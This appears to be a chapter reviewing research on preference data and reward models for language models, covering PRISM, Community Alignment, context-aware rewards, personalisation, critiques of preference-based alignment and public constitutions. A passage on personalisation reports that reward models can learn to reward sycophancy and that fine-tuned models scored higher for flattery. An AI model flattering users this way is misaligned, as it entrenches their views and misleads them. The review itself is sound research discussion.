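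A partial remedy is to measure the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They used Anthropic data in which some judges had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, but the models were not given information about which criterion each judge had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking replies by a score near the bottom of their range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method suits cases where developers want to avoid anything that one group strongly rejects, but it would be a poor way to choose poems because it would favour inoffensive ones.

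### Who gives the feedback

Most preference datasets contain little information about the judges. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and values, and had them rate answers from 21 language models in late 2023. The participants chose their own topics, but the researchers encouraged conversations about values and controversial issues. Even when several people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, they preferred different answers.

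No model satisfied a majority. The most popular model among the American participants had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if people chose at random. The researchers also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that people rated poorly on average. A panel of 100 white Americans picked models with higher average ratings across the population than a representative panel did, but non-white participants were worse off. All the participants spoke English, and the models are now old, so the rankings matter less than how much they depended on who took part.

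*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey, found that the answers people are given to choose from also limit what developers can learn. It covered 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample from each country. Participants chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Some sets of answers ranged from traditional or religious values to secular ones, and others ranged from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, although the most common position was near the middle.

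The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of participants' preferences. This affects training because judges can't choose an answer they never see. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, but if all four candidate answers are secular, their choices can't show that preference.

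When models wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets of four included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of prompt to collect the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. In their experiments, sets that one model wrote this way were better for teaching a range of values than independent answers from 21 models.

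Collecting human choices on this scale is expensive. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, instead turned answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 artificial preference records for 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged responses from models trained on these records more representative of their national values. But someone can recognise an answer as typical of their country and still want a different one. *Whose Norms?* (2026) studies this conflict by asking 200 people in five countries to choose between cultural expectations and personal preference. Preferences varied so much within each country in the Community Alignment survey that a user's nationality alone is a weak guide to what they want.

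### How context changes the better answer

Even one person's preference depends on the situation. Suppose a user asks for two sentences about their grandmother's death, and a model writes two versions.

> A: Rosa Martin died on Tuesday, aged 84. The funeral is at St Mark's on Friday at two.

> B: My grandmother kept every birthday card we ever sent her. On Tuesday, at 84, she left us the box.

| Context | When A is better | When B is better |
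|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The text is a newspaper notice | The text opens a eulogy |
| Audience | A five-year-old, who may think "left us" means she went away | Cousins who already know the arrangements |
| The author's intention | To keep their grief private | To show what she was like |
| Culture | Readers expect an announcement to give only the facts | Readers expect a personal tribute |
| The user's history | They cut figures of speech from earlier drafts | They asked for more warmth in earlier drafts |

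A labeller who sees only the request has to guess the context. If one labeller imagines a notice and another a eulogy, their choices will look like a disagreement about quality, although each version is clearly better for the use its labeller imagined.

Users can easily state a text's purpose and audience. Their intention is harder to state, because a writer may only discover what they want to say on seeing a draft that fails to say it. Standards of good writing also vary by culture, and a reward model may not work equally well in every language. In *Beyond Correctness*, the best reward model's accuracy was 8.5 points lower in Chinese than in English. The Chinese test used different texts and annotators, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of culture alone.

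### Reward models that use context

A context-conditioned reward model receives a description of the situation along with the prompt and the output. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the problem into finding the right context and judging the outputs in that context. Let Δ be how much better one output is than another for the user, and Δ̂ the reward model's prediction of this difference. If c is the real context and ĉ is the one the system assumed, then

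|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the real context. The second is the change in its prediction caused by using the wrong context.

One of their examples is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the version about vitamins and history, while a student in a business competition needs the one about sales. Suppose the sales version is 2 points better for the business student. A model that knows about the competition predicts 1.5, but a model that assumes a nutrition class predicts −1. The second prediction is off by 3 points, 2.5 of which come from assuming the wrong context.

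Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples of this kind, paired so that the better answer in one context is the worse answer in the other. Without the context, no model can do better than chance. With a description of the scenario, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. A reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.9% before training on such examples and 96.2% afterwards. On another set of context-dependent examples, the same training raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

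These results cover only the judging step. The researchers also tested the trained model on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4 guessing a context for each prompt, and accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could see which answer the voter had picked before it described the context. That test leaks the answer, so it doesn't fairly measure performance, but the small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the vote suggests that finding the context is harder than judging with it.

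A user's past choices can supply some of the context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. They then had GPT-4 Turbo infer a profile from some of these choices. The reward model correctly predicted 52.8% of further choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people are probably less consistent than invented users with fixed profiles.

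### Personalised rewards

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a new analysis of the PRISM data, argues that combining everyone's choices into one reward serves some users better than others, and suggests personalised outputs as one response. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X*. In September 2025 they invited back 530 PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to talk to four models without knowing which was which.

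The generic model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers fine-tuned one copy with DPO on the pooled choices of all PRISM participants. They trained another copy on the same choices but also learned a code for each person, the length of ten tokens, which the program put before that person's prompts. The fourth model had no new training, but its prompt included a description of the user. The last column of the table uses a 100-point scale.

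| Model | Chosen for its first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people, and the personal code added only about 1.5 points. People may share more preferences than advocates of personalisation assume, or a few dozen ratings per person may be too few to learn from. Descriptions in the prompt did poorly mostly because the answers were shorter, so the result doesn't show that such descriptions are useless.

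Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, it ranked the four models much as people did. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, whereas participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Researchers who test personalisation only on simulated users may therefore miss differences between individuals.

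The main objection to personalisation is that it can entrench a user's views. A reward model trained on one user's choices can learn to reward sycophancy. The user then encounters fewer challenges to their views, becomes more confident, and makes choices that strengthen the pattern. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their conversations with a system. Measuring how well a system satisfies preferences therefore can't show whether it has respected what people want or changed it.

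PRISM-X offers some support for this worry. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI grader scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for presenting themselves as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after a correction for length. But the grader's scores for the pooled and personalised models were grouped together, so these scores don't show that personalisation itself increased either trait. The experiment also took an average of 52 minutes, too short to show whether anyone's views hardened.

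The risk depends on what the system personalises. Remembering that a user dislikes metaphors changes the style of an answer, while remembering their politics may change which facts it includes. Participants found it more acceptable for a system to use preferences they had deliberately given (rated 74.2 out of 100) than to infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits (52.5). A system that shows users their profile and lets them edit it would fit these attitudes better than one that builds a profile without asking.

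### The case against preferences as the target

Methods that aggregate preferences better or take more context into account still aim to satisfy preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that aim.

1. A preference says only that one option ranks above another. People arrive at that ranking from reasons and values, which the ranking leaves out.
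2. People can't always put their values on one scale, so they sometimes have no preference between two options and don't regard them as equal either.
3. Rationality doesn't require them to fill these gaps, so a rational person need not be an expected-utility maximiser, someone who gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest average.
4. Even perfectly consistent preferences may be unacceptable, for instance if they ignore other people's interests.
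5. Preferences change over time and between situations, so a general assistant has no single set of them to satisfy.
6. An AI system should therefore meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

The first premise matters most for creative work. Words such as "beautiful", "funny" and "honest" both describe a thing and evaluate it, while "preferred" only evaluates it. Knowing that an editor cut a joke because it was cruel helps to predict what they will do with the next cruel joke. Someone who knows only that the editor preferred the version without the joke might conclude that the editor dislikes jokes.

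For the second premise, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a wealthier country without political freedom. If the person valued the two options equally, a small pay rise in one country would settle the choice. It may not, so the person's preferences have a gap here rather than a tie, and a single reward cannot represent that gap.

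The third premise concerns John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One condition is completeness, which requires a person to be able to rank any two options, even if only as equally good. Its defenders argue that people who can't do this can be led into a loss. Suppose a woman can't rank a research job at £40,000 against a teaching job, and can't rank the teaching job against the same research job at £39,000. She might swap the higher-paid research job for the teaching job, then swap that for the lower-paid research job, and end up £1,000 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and by Petersen showing that she can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. She then keeps the teaching job without having ranked the two jobs.

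This reply shows that gaps need not be irrational, but not that they are common when people judge text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. The argument has little force against a reward for choosing between two limericks, but much more against a single reward for an assistant that writes limericks, gives medical information and advises people on whether to emigrate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO still learns from preference data, so switching to it doesn't avoid the argument.

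The standards for a role can explain differences in how models should behave that preferences alone don't explain. A tool for novelists should be able to write a convincing liar, while a medical assistant should not lie to a patient, even one who would prefer a comforting answer. But people also disagree about the standards. If they vote on them, the developer needs a voting rule, and if they negotiate, someone has to decide who takes part.

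### The case for preferences

Preferences have the advantage of being observable. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, without settling what the good life is or which of someone's reasons is the real one. A developer can count choices, publish them and check whether a reward model predicts them. Someone has to interpret a standard such as "be a good assistant", and may bring in their own tastes.

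Relying on preferences also respects people's right to choose for themselves. A reader who likes rhyming verse doesn't have to justify that preference, and a developer who overrides it needs a better reason than experts' taste for free verse. This argument is stronger for creative work than for safety, since a bad poem that pleases its reader harms nobody.

There is also some evidence that people's preferences are fairly stable. When the PRISM-X participants saw the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted, although most now used language models more often. But the descriptions were general, and people may tend to endorse their own words.

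A developer who wants to follow people's choices has to decide which choices count, because different measures of preference can disagree. In the same experiment, the model a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72.3% of cases. But these explicit measures matched behaviour, such as which model the participant wrote to most, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Chance alone would give roughly 25% with four models.

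The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating a judgement about one standard as if it were an overall preference. Developers could still collect comparisons but ask a narrower question, such as which of two answers is more honest. People's choices would then be evidence about whether an output meets an agreed standard, and how much that evidence matters would depend on the standard.

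### Letting the public choose the rules

Developers usually write the constitutions that guide their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tested an alternative called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot on an online platform and voted on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

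Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic's staff still made many of the decisions about the public constitution, removing some statements, merging others and rewriting them in a form suitable for training.

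In 2025, OpenAI tried a more limited form of consultation, in which the public gave its views and the company decided which to accept. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses and compared their views with its published rules. The participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some of the rules.

Other researchers have used a model to look for agreement directly. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind collected written opinions on political questions from small groups in Britain and trained a language model to write statements that each group would approve. Participants preferred the model's best statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. The statements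 therefore depended on what people had said and were not just bland enough to please anyone.

Selecting rules for broad support tends to leave out the ones people disagree about most. Anthropic's organisers excluded statements that divided the participants into opposing groups. A public constitution written this way can require a model to be accurate and impartial, but it gives less guidance on questions such as whether a reply to a grieving user should mention God. The developer's choices and the model's earlier training still determine the answer to such questions, unless the user supplies the context.
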